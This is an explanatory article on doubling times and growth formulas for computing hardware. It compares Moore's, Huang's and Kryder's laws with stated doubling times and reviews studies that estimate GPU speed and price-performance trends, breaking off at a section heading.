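# Doubling times, named laws and the choice of a growth model for forecasting computing hardware

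## Growth rates, doubling times and what hardware performance means

Computing hardware has improved roughly exponentially for decades. People who plan data centres, write export rules or forecast the progress of artificial intelligence often need to project that improvement, usually to estimate how much computing one chip, or one dollar spent on chips, will deliver ten years from now. A forecaster picks a growth rule and applies it to today's figure. Many use a familiar rule such as Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Others choose their own doubling time, or fit a curve whose growth rate can change over time. Small differences between rules matter a good deal over a decade. Doubling every two years multiplies today's figure by 32, while doubling every two and a half years multiplies it by 16.

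### The formula and its conversions

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in every period of equal length. Write P0 for its value today, t for the years that pass and T for the doubling time, and the formula is:

P(t) = P0 × 2^(t/T)

After T years the exponent equals 1 and the quantity has doubled; after 2T years it has quadrupled. Authors also express the same growth as a percentage per year, or in orders of magnitude per year (one order of magnitude is a factor of ten). Setting t to one year gives the conversions:

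- annual growth rate: g = 2^(1/T) − 1
- doubling time from an annual rate: T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)
- orders of magnitude per year: log10(2) / T, or about 0.301 / T

A doubling time of 2.5 years means growth of about 32% a year, because 2^(1/2.5) is about 1.32. This is 0.301 / 2.5, or about 0.12, orders of magnitude a year, so a tenfold gain takes about 8.3 years.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Factor after ten years |
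|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 26% | 0.10 | 10 |
| 2.5 years | 32% | 0.12 | 16 |
| 2 years | 41% | 0.15 | 32 |
| 1.5 years | 59% | 0.20 | 102 |
| 1 year | 100% | 0.30 | 1,024 |
| 9 months | 152% | 0.40 | about 10,300 |

Doubling every 18 months is about the same growth rate as a hundredfold gain every decade, as Cook points out on his blog. The first gives ln(2)/1.5 = 0.462 per year, and the second gives ln(100)/10 = 0.461. These are continuous rates, equivalent to annual growth of 59%. Misreading them as 46% annual growth gives a factor of 44 after a decade instead of about 100.

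Published figures contain slips of this kind. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps databases on AI hardware, reports in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) that the energy efficiency of leading chips is rising roughly 40% a year and doubling about every 2.7 years. At 40% a year, efficiency would double in 2.1 years, while a doubling time of 2.7 years corresponds to growth of 29% a year. Over ten years, efficiency would increase 29-fold at the faster rate and 13-fold at the slower one, so it is worth recomputing any quoted rate before using it.

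Charts of hardware progress nearly always have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal distances stand for equal ratios: the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. The reason is visible in the formula. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log P(t) = log P0 + (log 2 / T) × t

which is the equation of a straight line in t. Each doubling climbs the same height and takes the same time. The slope of the line gives the doubling time, and a bend in it means that the growth rate has changed. A reader of Cook's blog offered a homelier version: at a doubling every 18 months, the number needs one more digit every five years. The number grows exponentially while its length grows linearly.

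Multiplying every value in a series by the same constant doesn't change the doubling time, because it shifts the line on a logarithmic plot up or down without changing its slope.

### Which quantity is growing

The formula fits any quantity, and hardware offers several that people run together.

Moore's law concerns transistors, the tiny switches that make up circuits. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) notes that writers often simplify it to computing performance doubling every two years. But transistor counts and performance can grow at different rates. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that, in chips common in machine learning, transistor counts doubled every 2.9 years and speed every 2.3 years. Designers evidently got some of the extra speed by using the transistors better.

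Speed is usually measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A floating-point operation is one addition or multiplication of numbers that can have a fractional part. A teraFLOP/s (TFLOP/s) is a trillion of these operations per second. Most of the data come from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many operations in parallel. Their makers designed them for games, and they are now the main hardware for AI.

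A buyer on a fixed budget cares about speed per dollar, or price-performance, which can improve even as chips get more expensive. Nvidia's flagship AI chip cost $5,700 in 2016 (the P100) and $34,000 in 2022 (the H100), but the H100 performs seventeen times as much computation per dollar, according to Epoch AI.

When speed and price both grow exponentially, the growth rate of the ratio is the difference between the two. In doubling times:

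1 / T(speed per dollar) = 1 / T(speed) − 1 / T(price)

Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years, release prices roughly every 5 years and power consumption roughly every 15. Subtracting the growth rate of price or power from that of speed gives a doubling time of about 2.0 years for speed per dollar and 1.6 years for speed per watt. These are rough estimates, and a direct fit to price-performance may give a different result, partly because prices are harder to find than speeds. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* had speeds for 1,848 GPUs but both speed and price for only 470.

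FLOP/s per dollar is a chip's speed divided by its purchase price, while FLOP per dollar counts the operations each dollar buys over a period of use. The second measure therefore depends on the period chosen, which the unit may not show. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, takes a chip that performs about 10^15 FLOP/s and costs about $40,000, multiplies its speed by the 31.5 million seconds in a year, divides by the price and rounds the result to 10^18 FLOP per year per dollar. A longer period of use would raise the figure, but the doubling time does not change if the period is the same for every chip.

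Speed per watt matters most where electricity limits computing more than money does. Analysts generally calculate it by dividing a chip's speed by its thermal design power, the heat that its cooling system must be able to carry away, which approximates the power the chip draws in use.

Total installed compute is the combined capacity of all the chips in existence. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures it in H100-equivalents, which are the number of chips multiplied by the ratio of each chip's peak 8-bit speed to that of the H100. This total depends on how many chips are made and sold, and it grows much faster than the speed of any one chip. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, whereas performance per chip has grown by a factor of about 1.6 a year since 2015, doubling every 18 months.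 The nine-month figure describes new capacity per quarter, not the accumulated stock. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025 and 16 million were in operation, assuming that chips take one quarter to go from sale to use.

### Number formats

A FLOP/s figure means little without the number format used. Chips store each number in 32 bits in FP32, 16 in FP16 and its variant BF16, 8 in FP8 and INT8, and 4 in FP4 and INT4. The INT formats hold only whole numbers. More bits give more precision but take more memory and circuitry, so as a rough rule, halving the number of bits doubles the operations per second.

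The gains on real chips have been larger than that rule implies. Epoch AI found in its 2023 data that machine learning chips ran on average about 8 times faster in FP16 than in FP32, and about 13 times faster in INT8. On the H100, the ratios were about 15 and 30. Much of the excess comes from tensor cores, circuits that Nvidia introduced in 2017 to multiply small matrices in a single operation. Each first-generation core could multiply two 4×4 matrices of 16-bit numbers and add a third, performing 64 multiply-and-add steps in one clock cycle. AI work gets the full benefit because it is mostly matrix multiplication, but other software may get little.

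A change of number format raises a performance series only once, but a trend fitted across the jump makes it look like fast growth. An eightfold jump equals three doublings, or nearly seven years of progress at one doubling every 2.3 years. The comparison of the P100 with the H100 seems to include such a jump. The H100 costs six times as much and delivers seventeen times the computation per dollar, which implies about a hundred times the speed after six years. At the FP32 trend of one doubling every 2.3 years, speed would increase only about 6-fold in that time. Multiplying this by the H100's 15-fold speed advantage in FP16 over FP32 gives 90, close to the whole gain. The seventeenfold gain in computation per dollar is equivalent to a doubling every 1.5 years, whereas the same overview gives a doubling time of roughly 2.5 years for the longer trend.

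Del Sozzo and colleagues object to performance series that mix number formats, specifically Huang's law, a named trend for GPUs. They argue that measuring older chips in FP16 and newer ones in FP4 inflates the estimate of progress to nearly double what they find, and that formats cannot plausibly keep shrinking. They seem right about future progress, since AI formats have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4 and few halvings remain. But their objection is a little harsh when applied to past progress, because developers who moved their work to a smaller format did get the extra speed.

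The number format can reverse a price-performance ranking. In Epoch AI's 2023 data, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, a consumer graphics card, had the best price-performance in FP32. In INT4, Nvidia's RTX 4090 delivered about ten times as many operations per dollar.

Chip makers' specification sheets often advertise a "sparse" speed. Recent Nvidia chips can skip part of the arithmetic when at least two of every four neighbouring values are zero, which doubles the nominal speed. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) starts from the advertised 16-bit speed of Nvidia's 72-GPU GB200 system, 360,000 TFLOP/s, halves it to get the speed for ordinary "dense" arithmetic, and divides by 72 to get 2,500 TFLOP/s per GPU. A forecaster who compares one chip's dense speed with the next chip's sparse speed will overstate the speedup by a factor of two.

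### Peak and achieved speed

All these figures are peak speeds, which a chip would reach only if its arithmetic units never had to wait. In practice, they often wait for data from memory or other chips. Epoch AI cites actual speeds of 5–20% of peak for common supercomputer workloads and 20–70% for training machine learning models.

For language models the standard measure of the gap is model FLOPs utilisation. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) defines it as

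utilisation = (tokens per second × operations needed per token) / peak operations per second

where a token is a word or a piece of one. The numerator counts only the operations that the model requires, so repeated work earns no credit.

The result depends on which peak is used as the denominator. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia et al., 2026) reports 858 useful TFLOP/s per GPU while training a model of 1.2 trillion parameters on Nvidia's B300 chips. That is 38% of the B300's dense 16-bit peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s. However, the run did much of its arithmetic in an 8-bit format, and if the 8-bit peak is twice as high, the share falls to 19%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also uses 2,250 TFLOP/s as the denominator, and reports 21% for steady training on the B300 and 18% when the average includes the slow periods after restarts.

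Low utilisation does not affect a forecast of growth rates if it stays constant, because it reduces speed by the same factor every year. A change in utilisation over time alters the doubling time of achieved speed. Suppose peak speed doubles every 2.5 years, and so rises 16-fold in a decade, while utilisation falls from 40% to 20%. Achieved speed then rises only 8-fold, doubling every 3.3 years.

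There is some reason to expect a downward drift. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory size and bandwidth (the rate at which data reach the chip) doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years, much more slowly than 16-bit speed, so a program that moves a lot of data will leave more of each new chip idle. The drift can also go upward, in which case peak speed understates progress for a particular use. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents, measured by an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips, grew 4.6 times in a year, while the world's 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times.

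### Three ways to state a growth rule

After choosing the quantity and the format, a forecaster can use a named law. Moore's law gives a doubling every two years, and Huang's law, named after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, gives a 25-fold gain in GPU performance every five years. Either law supplies a value of T for the exponential formula, so the forecaster only has to estimate today's level.

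A forecast based on a stated doubling time T uses the same formula, but the forecaster estimates T from data on the quantity being forecast and can give a range for it, so others can check the claim. The forecast still assumes that T stays constant throughout.

A custom curve drops that assumption but needs more parameters, such as a date at which growth slows or a ceiling. *GATE* sets a ceiling of 10^23 FLOP per year per dollar, derived from an upper bound on operations per joule, the price of energy and a ten-year working life for the hardware. It acknowledges that another bottleneck may limit growth first. Starting from its initial value of 10^18, performance that doubled every 2.5 years would take about 41 years to reach the ceiling. Such a ceiling therefore affects a ten-year forecast only if growth begins to slow long before reaching it, and the forecaster has to find evidence for when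 that slowing starts.

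## Named laws compared with a stated doubling time

A forecaster who picks a named law still has to decide which growth rate the name stands for. Electrical engineers don't have this problem with Ohm's law because they all use the same equation relating voltage, current and resistance. Ross (2003) contrasts such laws with Moore's law and other popular sayings about technology, which are "folksy rules of thumb". People adjust rules of thumb as they go, and Moore's law has stood for at least three doubling times. Doubling every 24, 18 or 12 months gives growth of 32, 102 or 1,024 times over ten years.

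### How Moore's law came to have three rates

*Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) started from the cost of making a chip. A chip with few components (transistors, resistors and so on) has a high cost per component, because the silicon and the package cost about the same however few it holds. A chip with very many components is more likely to contain a defect, so the maker has to discard more chips. The cost per component is lowest at some number in between. Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, put this number at 50 for 1965 and observed that it had roughly doubled every year. If it kept doubling for another ten years, it would reach 65,000 in 1975.

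According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore drew his line through only five points, covering 1959 to 1964. His 1965 article also contains a slightly slower forecast, which he read off his cost curves: about 1,000 components by 1970, or a doubling every 14 months. In *Moore's Law at Forty*, Moore (2006) recalls a 1964 conference panel at which executives of several chip companies also made projections. Carver Mead, a professor at Caltech, coined the name "Moore's Law" about a decade after the article.

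Moore was at Intel by 1975, when he split the growth since 1959, about 65,000-fold on the annual doubling rule, into three factors in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975). The largest chips had grown 20 times in area, and finer lines had made components 32 times denser. The remaining factor of about 100 came from "cleverness" in the design of circuits and devices, which reduced the share of the surface used for wiring and insulation. Moore expected area and line width to keep improving at the same pace, but he thought cleverness could contribute only another factor of four, so he forecast that growth would slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade. The forecast fits his own numbers fairly well, since area and line width together had given a factor of 640 in sixteen years, or a doubling every 1.7 years.

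Mollick (2006) explains that Moore had expected charge-coupled devices, a new type of memory chip, to deliver the last gains from cleverness over the next five years. The devices were sensitive to natural background radiation and failed as a product, so growth slowed almost at once, earlier than Moore had expected. By the late 1970s the number of components per chip was doubling about every two years, the rate Moore had forecast, but chips held fewer components than he had predicted.

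The third rate, 18 months, came from David House, another Intel executive, and it concerned speed. House combined Moore's two-year doubling of components with the rise in clock speed, the number of steps a chip takes per second. When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add, so the clock had to supply the difference:

1/1.5 − 1/2 = 1/6

House's calculation only needed clock speeds to double every six years. They rose much faster than this at first, from about 5 MHz in 1981 to about 2 GHz in 2000. They then levelled off at around 3.5 GHz, because faster chips would have produced more heat than cooling systems could practically remove. People kept quoting House's result even though growth in clock speed, one of its two inputs, had stopped.

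People also kept attributing the 18-month doubling time to Moore. Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, quotes his denial: "I never said 18 months. I said one year, and then two years". Tuomi found the mistake in many places, including Intel's website, which in April 2002 dated the 18-month figure to Moore's 1965 article. The 2001 edition of the semiconductor industry's international roadmap defined Moore's law as a doubling every 18 months, but its near-term forecasts for microprocessors used a doubling time of three years. Over a decade, the first gives growth by a factor of 102 and the second by a factor of 10. Intel's *Press Kit* now defines the law as a doubling of transistors every two years with minimal rise in cost.

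### Tuomi's criticism and Kurzweil's reply

Tuomi's main complaint is that the law's meaning changed along with its rate. In 1965, Moore counted components on the chips with the lowest cost per component. In 1975, he counted them on the most complex chips anyone could make, and most of the chips Intel was making in 1977 and 1978 fell one to three orders of magnitude below the line for those chips. Other writers later applied the law to the processing power of a chip, then to the power of whole computers, then to the price of computing. Each of these is a separate claim and needs its own evidence. For example, one can't infer a change in price from a doubling of transistors without also knowing what chips cost.

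Tuomi goes further and argues that Moore's law "never was valid" in any of its common versions. The evidence for this is mixed. The chip that Moore cited in 1975 as proof of his earlier forecast was a memory chip with 16,384 bits. Moore plotted it at about 32,000 components but, as Tuomi shows, calculated as if it had 64,000. Intel soon withdrew the chip, so it was probably not the cheapest way to buy components either. The Computer History Museum and Mollick still treat the 1965 forecast as a success. It holds up well as a forecast of what was technically possible, because even at 32,000 components, Moore was too high by only a factor of two after ten years in which the count had grown several hundredfold.

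Tuomi also tests the law on Intel's microprocessors, from the first in 1971, with 2,250 transistors, to the Pentium 4 in 2000, with 42 million. Doubling every 18 months would have given about 1.5 billion transistors by 2000, roughly 35 times the actual number. Doubling every two years would have given 52 million. Tuomi counts the difference of 10 million as an error, but a forecast that is a quarter too high after 29 years is very good, and these figures seem to support the two-year version more than they undermine it.

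The growth was far from steady, however. Tuomi estimates that transistor counts doubled about every 22 months in the first decade of microprocessors, every 33 months in the period after the 80386 family appeared in the 1980s, and every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families. Counts then jumped as Intel moved cache memory, which is much denser than processing circuits, onto the processor chip. One version of the Celeron had 7.5 million transistors in June 1998, and its successor a couple of months later had 19 million, mostly because of the added memory. So the two-year rule fit the full 29 years well but could be badly wrong over five. If counts double every 54 months, they grow 2.2 times in five years, whereas the two-year rule gives 5.7 times.

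The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who had built a general theory of accelerating progress on trends like this one, published a reply to Tuomi in 2003. He argued that, whatever the exact doubling period for transistors, computing power has grown exponentially through several generations of technology, since before the first chip. This is a reasonable answer to someone who doubts that the growth was exponential at all, but it is less useful to a forecaster, who needs a particular number for a particular quantity. Kurzweil's long trend could continue while transistor counts stalled, and a data-centre planner who had relied on transistor counts would still be wrong.

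### Huang's law

Huang's law is much younger than Moore's but also has several versions. In 2018 Jensen Huang told Nvidia's developer conference that the company's GPUs were 25 times faster than five years earlier, whereas Moore's law would have given a tenfold gain. Tenfold in five years corresponds to House's 18-month doubling time. Moore's own two-year doubling time would have given only a 5.7-fold gain. A weaker version of Huang's law is that GPU performance more than doubles every two years. At the Computex trade fair in 2024, Nvidia presented a gain of 1,000 times in eight years.

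| Version | Quantity | Doubling time | Factor after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore, 1965 | components per chip at lowest cost per component | 1 year | 1,024 |
| Moore, 1975 | components on the most complex chips | 2 years | 32 |
| House | chip speed | 1.5 years | 102 |
| Huang, weak version | GPU performance | under 2 years | over 32 |
| Huang, 2018 | GPU performance, 25 times in five years | 1.1 years | 625 |
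| Huang, 2024 | peak AI speed in any number format, 1,000 times in eight years | 0.8 years | about 5,600 |

"Performance" in this table can include more than the speed of a chip. One of Huang's examples was the time needed to train AlexNet, an image-recognition network, which fell from six days on two of Nvidia's older graphics cards to 18 minutes on its DGX-2 server, a speedup of nearly 500 times. But the DGX-2 contains sixteen GPUs, so the gain per GPU is about 60 times, and some of that came from better software. Huang says that the progress comes from the whole system of chips, connections, memory and programs. Someone forecasting the speed of a single chip should not use a rate that includes all of them.

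The 1,000-fold claim is easier to take apart, because Del Sozzo and colleagues give its endpoints. The P100 of 2016 reached 19 TFLOP/s in FP16. The B200 of 2024 reaches 20,000 TFLOP/s in FP4 with sparsity. The two figures differ in number format and in the use of sparsity, and both differences can be removed:

- total gain: 20,000 / 19 ≈ 1,050
- format: two halvings, from 16 bits to 4, give a factor of about 4
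- sparsity: a factor of 2
- gain that remains: 1,050 / (4 × 2) ≈ 130
- doubling time: 8 / log2(130) ≈ 1.1 years

As a check, 20,000 divided by 8 is 2,500 TFLOP/s, which matches the dense 16-bit speed per GPU of Nvidia's GB200 system. Over a ten-year forecast, the headline rate multiplies speed by about 5,600 and the corrected rate by about 440.

The factor of 4 applies to this chip and may not hold for the next one. On the B300, FP4 runs about 3.1 times as fast as FP8, so dividing by 4 to convert FP4 speeds to FP16 would leave part of the gain from the number format in the trend.

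Del Sozzo and colleagues also object that Huang's law rests on only five GPUs and leaves out many years and devices. They calculate that it implies growth of 138% a year, 65 percentage points above the fastest trend they found in 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs. Without the gains from number format and sparsity, the 138% falls to about 84%, still somewhat above their fastest trend of 73%. The choice of starting date probably explains part of the remaining difference, because the P100 came out a year before Nvidia introduced tensor cores, which gave its 2017 chip about five times the FP16 speed of AMD's best. Removing a factor of five for tensor cores as well leaves a gain of about 26 times and raises the doubling time to 1.7 years.

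I am inclined to remove the gains from smaller number formats and sparsity from any forecast of raw speed, and to treat tensor cores as a source of uncertainty. A 4-bit number can't be shortened much further, and Nvidia's chips already have the gain from its present form of sparsity. Tensor cores are a real advance in circuit design, and designers may well find another improvement of this size, though nobody can say when.

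The 130-fold gain is also measured per chip, without accounting for price. The B200 joins two pieces of silicon but counts as a single GPU, and launch prices for the top Nvidia chips rose by about 23% a year. If prices rose at that rate between 2016 and 2024, they went up fivefold, and speed per dollar doubled only every 1.7 years.

### Kryder's law

For hard disks, a named law led to a dated forecast. In 2005 *Scientific American* gave the name Kryder's law to the rapid exponential growth in the amount of data that fits on a given area of disk. Mark Kryder was then chief technology officer of the disk maker Seagate. In 2009 he projected disk capacity for 2020 by assuming that density would keep growing by about 40% a year, doubling roughly every two years.

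A single platter in a laptop-sized drive held about 0.3 terabytes in 2009. Growth of 40% a year would have multiplied that by 40 in eleven years, to about 12 terabytes in 2020, but a platter then held only about 1 terabyte. Density had roughly tripled, doubling every six or seven years. Manufacturers had been counting on a new recording method that heats the disk surface with a laser, but it reached the market years later than planned.

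Anyone who had fitted a doubling time to the disks of the preceding years and extended it to 2020 would have missed by about as much, so the name did not cause the error. But "Kryder's law" sounds like something that will continue by itself, while "40% a year, provided that the new recording method arrives on time" includes a rate and a condition that the reader can check.

### The case for using a name

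A name like Moore's law is convenient because engineers, investors and civil servants all have some idea of what it means. Describing growth as "half the rate of Moore's law" gives them a quick sense of scale, but only if they have the same rate in mind.

A better argument is that some named laws have a mechanism behind them. To double the components on a given area of silicon, engineers have to shrink each component's length and width by about 30%, since 0.7 × 0.7 is roughly one half. Because a chip consists of a huge number of nearly identical parts, engineers can repeat this kind of shrinking, and twice as many parts can do about twice as many operations. Few other technologies can be improved this way. Drivers would want a car that went 1,600 miles on a gallon of petrol, about six doublings beyond an efficient car, but no comparable sequence of steps leads there. Wright's law, which ties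 falling cost to cumulative production, also proposes a cause and not just a rate.

Shrinking can't be the whole explanation, because computing kept improving after clock speeds stalled. Chip makers instead put several processing cores on each chip, which helped wherever programmers could divide the work among them. Whole computers also got faster exponentially before chips existed, and their energy efficiency improved at a similar pace (Koomey's law). Growth plausibly persisted because it happened at several levels at once. Chips improved, system designers removed the bottlenecks around them, users found work for the extra capacity, and companies switched to a new technology when an old one reached its limits. This supports expecting computing in general to keep growing, but gives no particular reason to expect the same doubling time after each switch.

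A well-known law can also affect what companies do. The Computer History Museum calls Moore's prediction a self-fulfilling prophecy and one of the driving principles of the semiconductor industry. Mollick describes how companies turned predictions based on the law into production goals, then took meeting those goals as confirmation of the law. Setting goals this way makes sense because chip makers have to begin research years before they sell the product, and with a shared timetable each company can estimate roughly what its rivals will have by then.

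Tuomi disagrees that the law drove anything. He attributes the industry's growth to unusual economic conditions, in which buyers took up almost any amount of computing that manufacturers could supply. The two accounts are compatible up to a point, because a timetable can coordinate companies only while customers pay for the results. Physical feasibility also matters, as Kryder's law showed. The industry's planners evidently did not feel bound by the popular version of Moore's law, since they quoted 18 months in their 2001 roadmap but planned on three years.

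Huang's law has less of this support. Nvidia can set itself a target and work towards it, but it also chooses which chips and number formats to include in the chart. An industry-wide roadmap at least involves other companies that would notice if a competitor changed the measure.

*It's Time to Redefine Moore's Law Again* (2017) defends this flexibility, presenting Moore's law as a fluid idea that takes new forms as the industry evolves and so cannot "end". Mollick makes a similar point less approvingly, arguing that the law looked like one accurate statement because people kept replacing it with a new one. This fluid definition may fairly describe how engineers use the term, but it is a poor basis for a forecast because no result would ever count as a miss.

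### The case for stating a doubling time

The alternative is to write the claim out in full. For the chips in Nvidia's chart, it might read: "Peak dense FP16 speed doubled about every 1.1 years from the P100 in 2016 to the B200 in 2024. This estimate uses two chips, and the period includes the introduction of tensor cores." This is clumsier than "Huang's law", but readers can see that it doesn't cover price or FP4 and that it uses only two chips. Someone with more data can replace the estimate without arguing about what Huang meant.

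A full statement should also give a range, such as "between 1.1 and 1.7 years". This is not a statistical interval, but it shows how much the doubling time depends on the treatment of tensor cores. Over ten years, these two values give growth of roughly 540 and 59 times, a ninefold difference that a single doubling time would hide.

A forecaster can cite a named law and state the doubling time together, for example by writing "We assume that transistor counts double every two years, as in Moore's 1975 forecast." This keeps the familiar reference and specifies the number. Citing the law without the number leaves the assumed doubling time unclear.

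A doubling time stated on its own, such as "GPU performance doubles every 1.1 years", has most of the defects of a named law. It omits the quantity, the format, the dates and the starting level. Moore's 1975 forecast was wrong because of its starting level, even though he had the right rate. The decimal point can also make the figure look more carefully measured than it is.

Even the dates can be ambiguous. Tuomi notes that 16-kilobit memory chips were available in 1976, but sales volumes suggest that 1983 is a better date for when they were cheapest to make. An analyst who dates some chips by their release and others by their peak sales can shift points by several years and make an irregular trend look smooth. The choice of chips matters as much, because the fastest chip each year may improve at a different rate from the one most people buy.

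The most serious omission from a stated doubling time is the cause of the growth. Suppose two lines of chips each became 16 times faster in four years, doubling every year. The first gained a factor of 4 from smaller number formats and a factor of 4 from better circuits, while the second gained the whole 16 from better circuits. If formats stop shrinking and circuits keep improving at their past pace in each line, the first line's doubling time lengthens to two years while the second's stays at one. Moore's 1975 speech is still a good example of how to account for this. His chart still showed components doubling every year, but he forecast a slower rate because he had worked out how much of the past growth came from cleverness and thought little more could be gained that way.

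## How a doubling time is estimated from hardware data

To estimate a doubling time, an analyst fits a line to the logarithm of performance over time. Before fitting, the analyst has to decide which quantity to follow, which chips to include, which number format to use, what counts as the price and which dates to cover. These choices affect the answer more than the fitting does. Three recent studies of AI hardware made them differently, and their doubling times range from 1.4 to almost 3 years.

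### The fit and its standard error

Write P for a chip's performance and t for its release date in years. The line to fit is the one that exponential growth makes on a logarithmic scale:

ln P = a + β × t

Real chips lie above and below any such line. Ordinary least squares, the usual method, picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. With t̄ and ȳ for the averages of t and ln P, its slope is

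β = Σ (t − t̄)(ln P − ȳ) / Σ (t − t̄)²

The doubling time is then T = ln 2 / β, and growth per year is e^β − 1.

The example below uses four Nvidia chips to show the calculation. Their speeds are for 16-bit operations on tensor cores and come from a table that Epoch AI publishes.

| Chip | Release | TFLOP/s | ln P |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | June 2017 | 120 | 4.79 |
| A100 | May 2020 | 310 | 5.74 |
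| H100 | September 2022 | 990 | 6.90 |
| B200 | March 2024 | 2,200 | 7.70 |

The slope is 0.432, which means growth of 54% a year and a doubling time of 1.60 years.

How uncertain the slope is depends on the scatter of the points and on the length of time they span:

σβ = s / √Σ (t − t̄)²

where s is the typical distance of a point from the line. A longer window helps a lot. With the same number of chips per year, doubling the window cuts the standard error of the slope to roughly a third.

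To turn this into an error for the doubling time, Del Sozzo and colleagues use the delta method, which treats the curve T = ln 2 / β as straight in the neighbourhood of the estimate. The steepness of that curve is ln 2 / β², so

σT = (ln 2 / β²) × σβ

For the four chips, σβ is 0.035 and σT is 0.13 years. Slow trends have much less certain doubling times because β is squared in the denominator of σT. The same σβ in a series that doubled every seven years would give a σT of about 2.5 years.

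Converting the ends of the slope's interval into doubling times is safer than using the delta method, whose symmetric interval is a poor approximation when the error is large. For 91 GPUs with 16-bit speeds, Epoch AI found in 2022 that speed per dollar grew by 0.131 orders of magnitude a year, with a 95% interval from 0.083 to 0.179. Dividing 0.301 by each of these gives a doubling time of 2.3 years, with an interval from 1.7 to 3.6. The delta method would have given an interval of roughly 1.5 to 3.1 years, which is too short at both ends.

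The choice of chips adds uncertainty that none of this covers. The same table lists the 2025 B300 at 2,500 TFLOP/s, hardly faster than the B200, and adding it to the four chips lengthens the doubling time to 1.7 years. Adding instead the 2016 P100, which had no tensor cores and reached only 21 TFLOP/s, shortens it to 1.3 years, a shift of more than two standard errors.

Chips of the same generation share most of their design and tend to fall on the same side of the fitted line, so a large sample of chips holds less information than the same number of independent measurements would. The 102 GPUs in Del Sozzo and colleagues' dataset come from only twelve generations, and a standard error that ignores this grouping comes out too small. The dataset also lists six versions of Nvidia's K40 as separate chips, whereas Epoch AI treats versions with essentially identical specifications as one.

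A close fit doesn't prove that the growth rate was steady either. A straight line explains 91% of the variation in the logarithm of 16-bit speed among those 102 GPUs. But the speeds run from 0.35 to 2,250 TFLOP/s, and a line would fit well over such a wide range even if growth had sped up and slowed down several times.

### Three studies

Epoch AI's 2022 study covers chips released between 2006 and 2021, an earlier period than the other two studies. It merged two existing datasets and removed duplicates, which left 470 GPUs from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, many of them consumer graphics cards. It excluded chips from before 2006 because GPUs of that time couldn't do general-purpose computing and most had no published peak speed. FP32 speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years.

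The study also fitted trends to two subsets of the GPUs. The first was GPUs that machine learning researchers use. Seventy-five papers on milestone models named 42 GPUs, of which 26 were in the dataset, and the speed per dollar of those 26 doubled every 2.07 years. The second subset was the 57 GPUs that offered the best speed per dollar in their month, for which the doubling time was 2.95 years.

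Epoch AI doubts that the faster figure reflects faster improvement in hardware. The older GPUs in the machine learning subset were middling value for their time, while the newest were among the best. Laboratories had apparently started buying better-value chips, which steepens the trend even if the chips on offer improve no faster. The difference could also be chance, since the interval for the 26 GPUs runs from 1.54 to 3.13 years. Epoch AI calls the slower trend of the monthly best GPUs statistically significant, but this is borderline. The difference in slopes is almost exactly 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold, if the two samples are treated as independent, and they aren't, because the 57 GPUs are among the 470.

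Del Sozzo and colleagues studied only Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, on the grounds that these are by far the most common chips for AI work. From all 102 GPUs released from 2007 to 2025, they estimated doubling times of 1.43 years for FP16 speed and 1.67 years for FP32 speed. For the 68 GPUs with launch prices they could find, FP16 speed per dollar grew by 41% a year and FP32 speed per dollar by 31%, equivalent to doubling times of 2.0 and 2.5 years.

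They also fitted the fastest GPU of each year, 18 in all. Compared with the whole range, these chips gained speed a little faster, with FP16 speed doubling every 1.32 years, but their prices also rose faster and their speed per dollar improved more slowly. "Top" chips here are the fastest at any price, whereas in the 2022 study they are the best value for money.

Epoch AI's 2026 estimate uses sales. It covers 24 chips from several companies over the twelve quarters from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. For each quarter it divides the performance of all the chips sold by the money spent on them:

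performance per dollar = Σ (performance × units sold) / Σ (price × units sold)

A chip that accounts for a third of the spending has a third of the weight. The line through the twelve quarterly values rises by 49% a year (90% interval: 36% to 66%), which gives a doubling time of 1.7 years (1.4 to 2.3).

| Study | Sample | Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs | FP32 speed per dollar | 33% | 2.46 years |
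| | 26 GPUs used in machine learning | FP32 speed per dollar | 40% | 2.07 years |
| | 57 GPUs, best value each month | FP32 speed per dollar | 26% | 2.95 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 | 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs | FP16 speed | 62% | 1.43 years |
| | the same 102 | FP32 speed | 51% | 1.67 years |
| | 68 with launch prices | FP16 speed per dollar | 41% | 2.0 years |
| | the same 68 | FP32 speed per dollar | 31% | 2.5 years |
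| Epoch AI, 2026 | 24 chips, weighted by spending | performance per dollar, adjusted for number format | 49% | 1.7 years |

In 2022 Epoch AI considered a doubling time below two years implausible for GPU price-performance, but its later estimate is below two years. Hardware progress may have sped up, though the two estimates differ in too many other ways to tell from the table.

### Tensor cores and number formats

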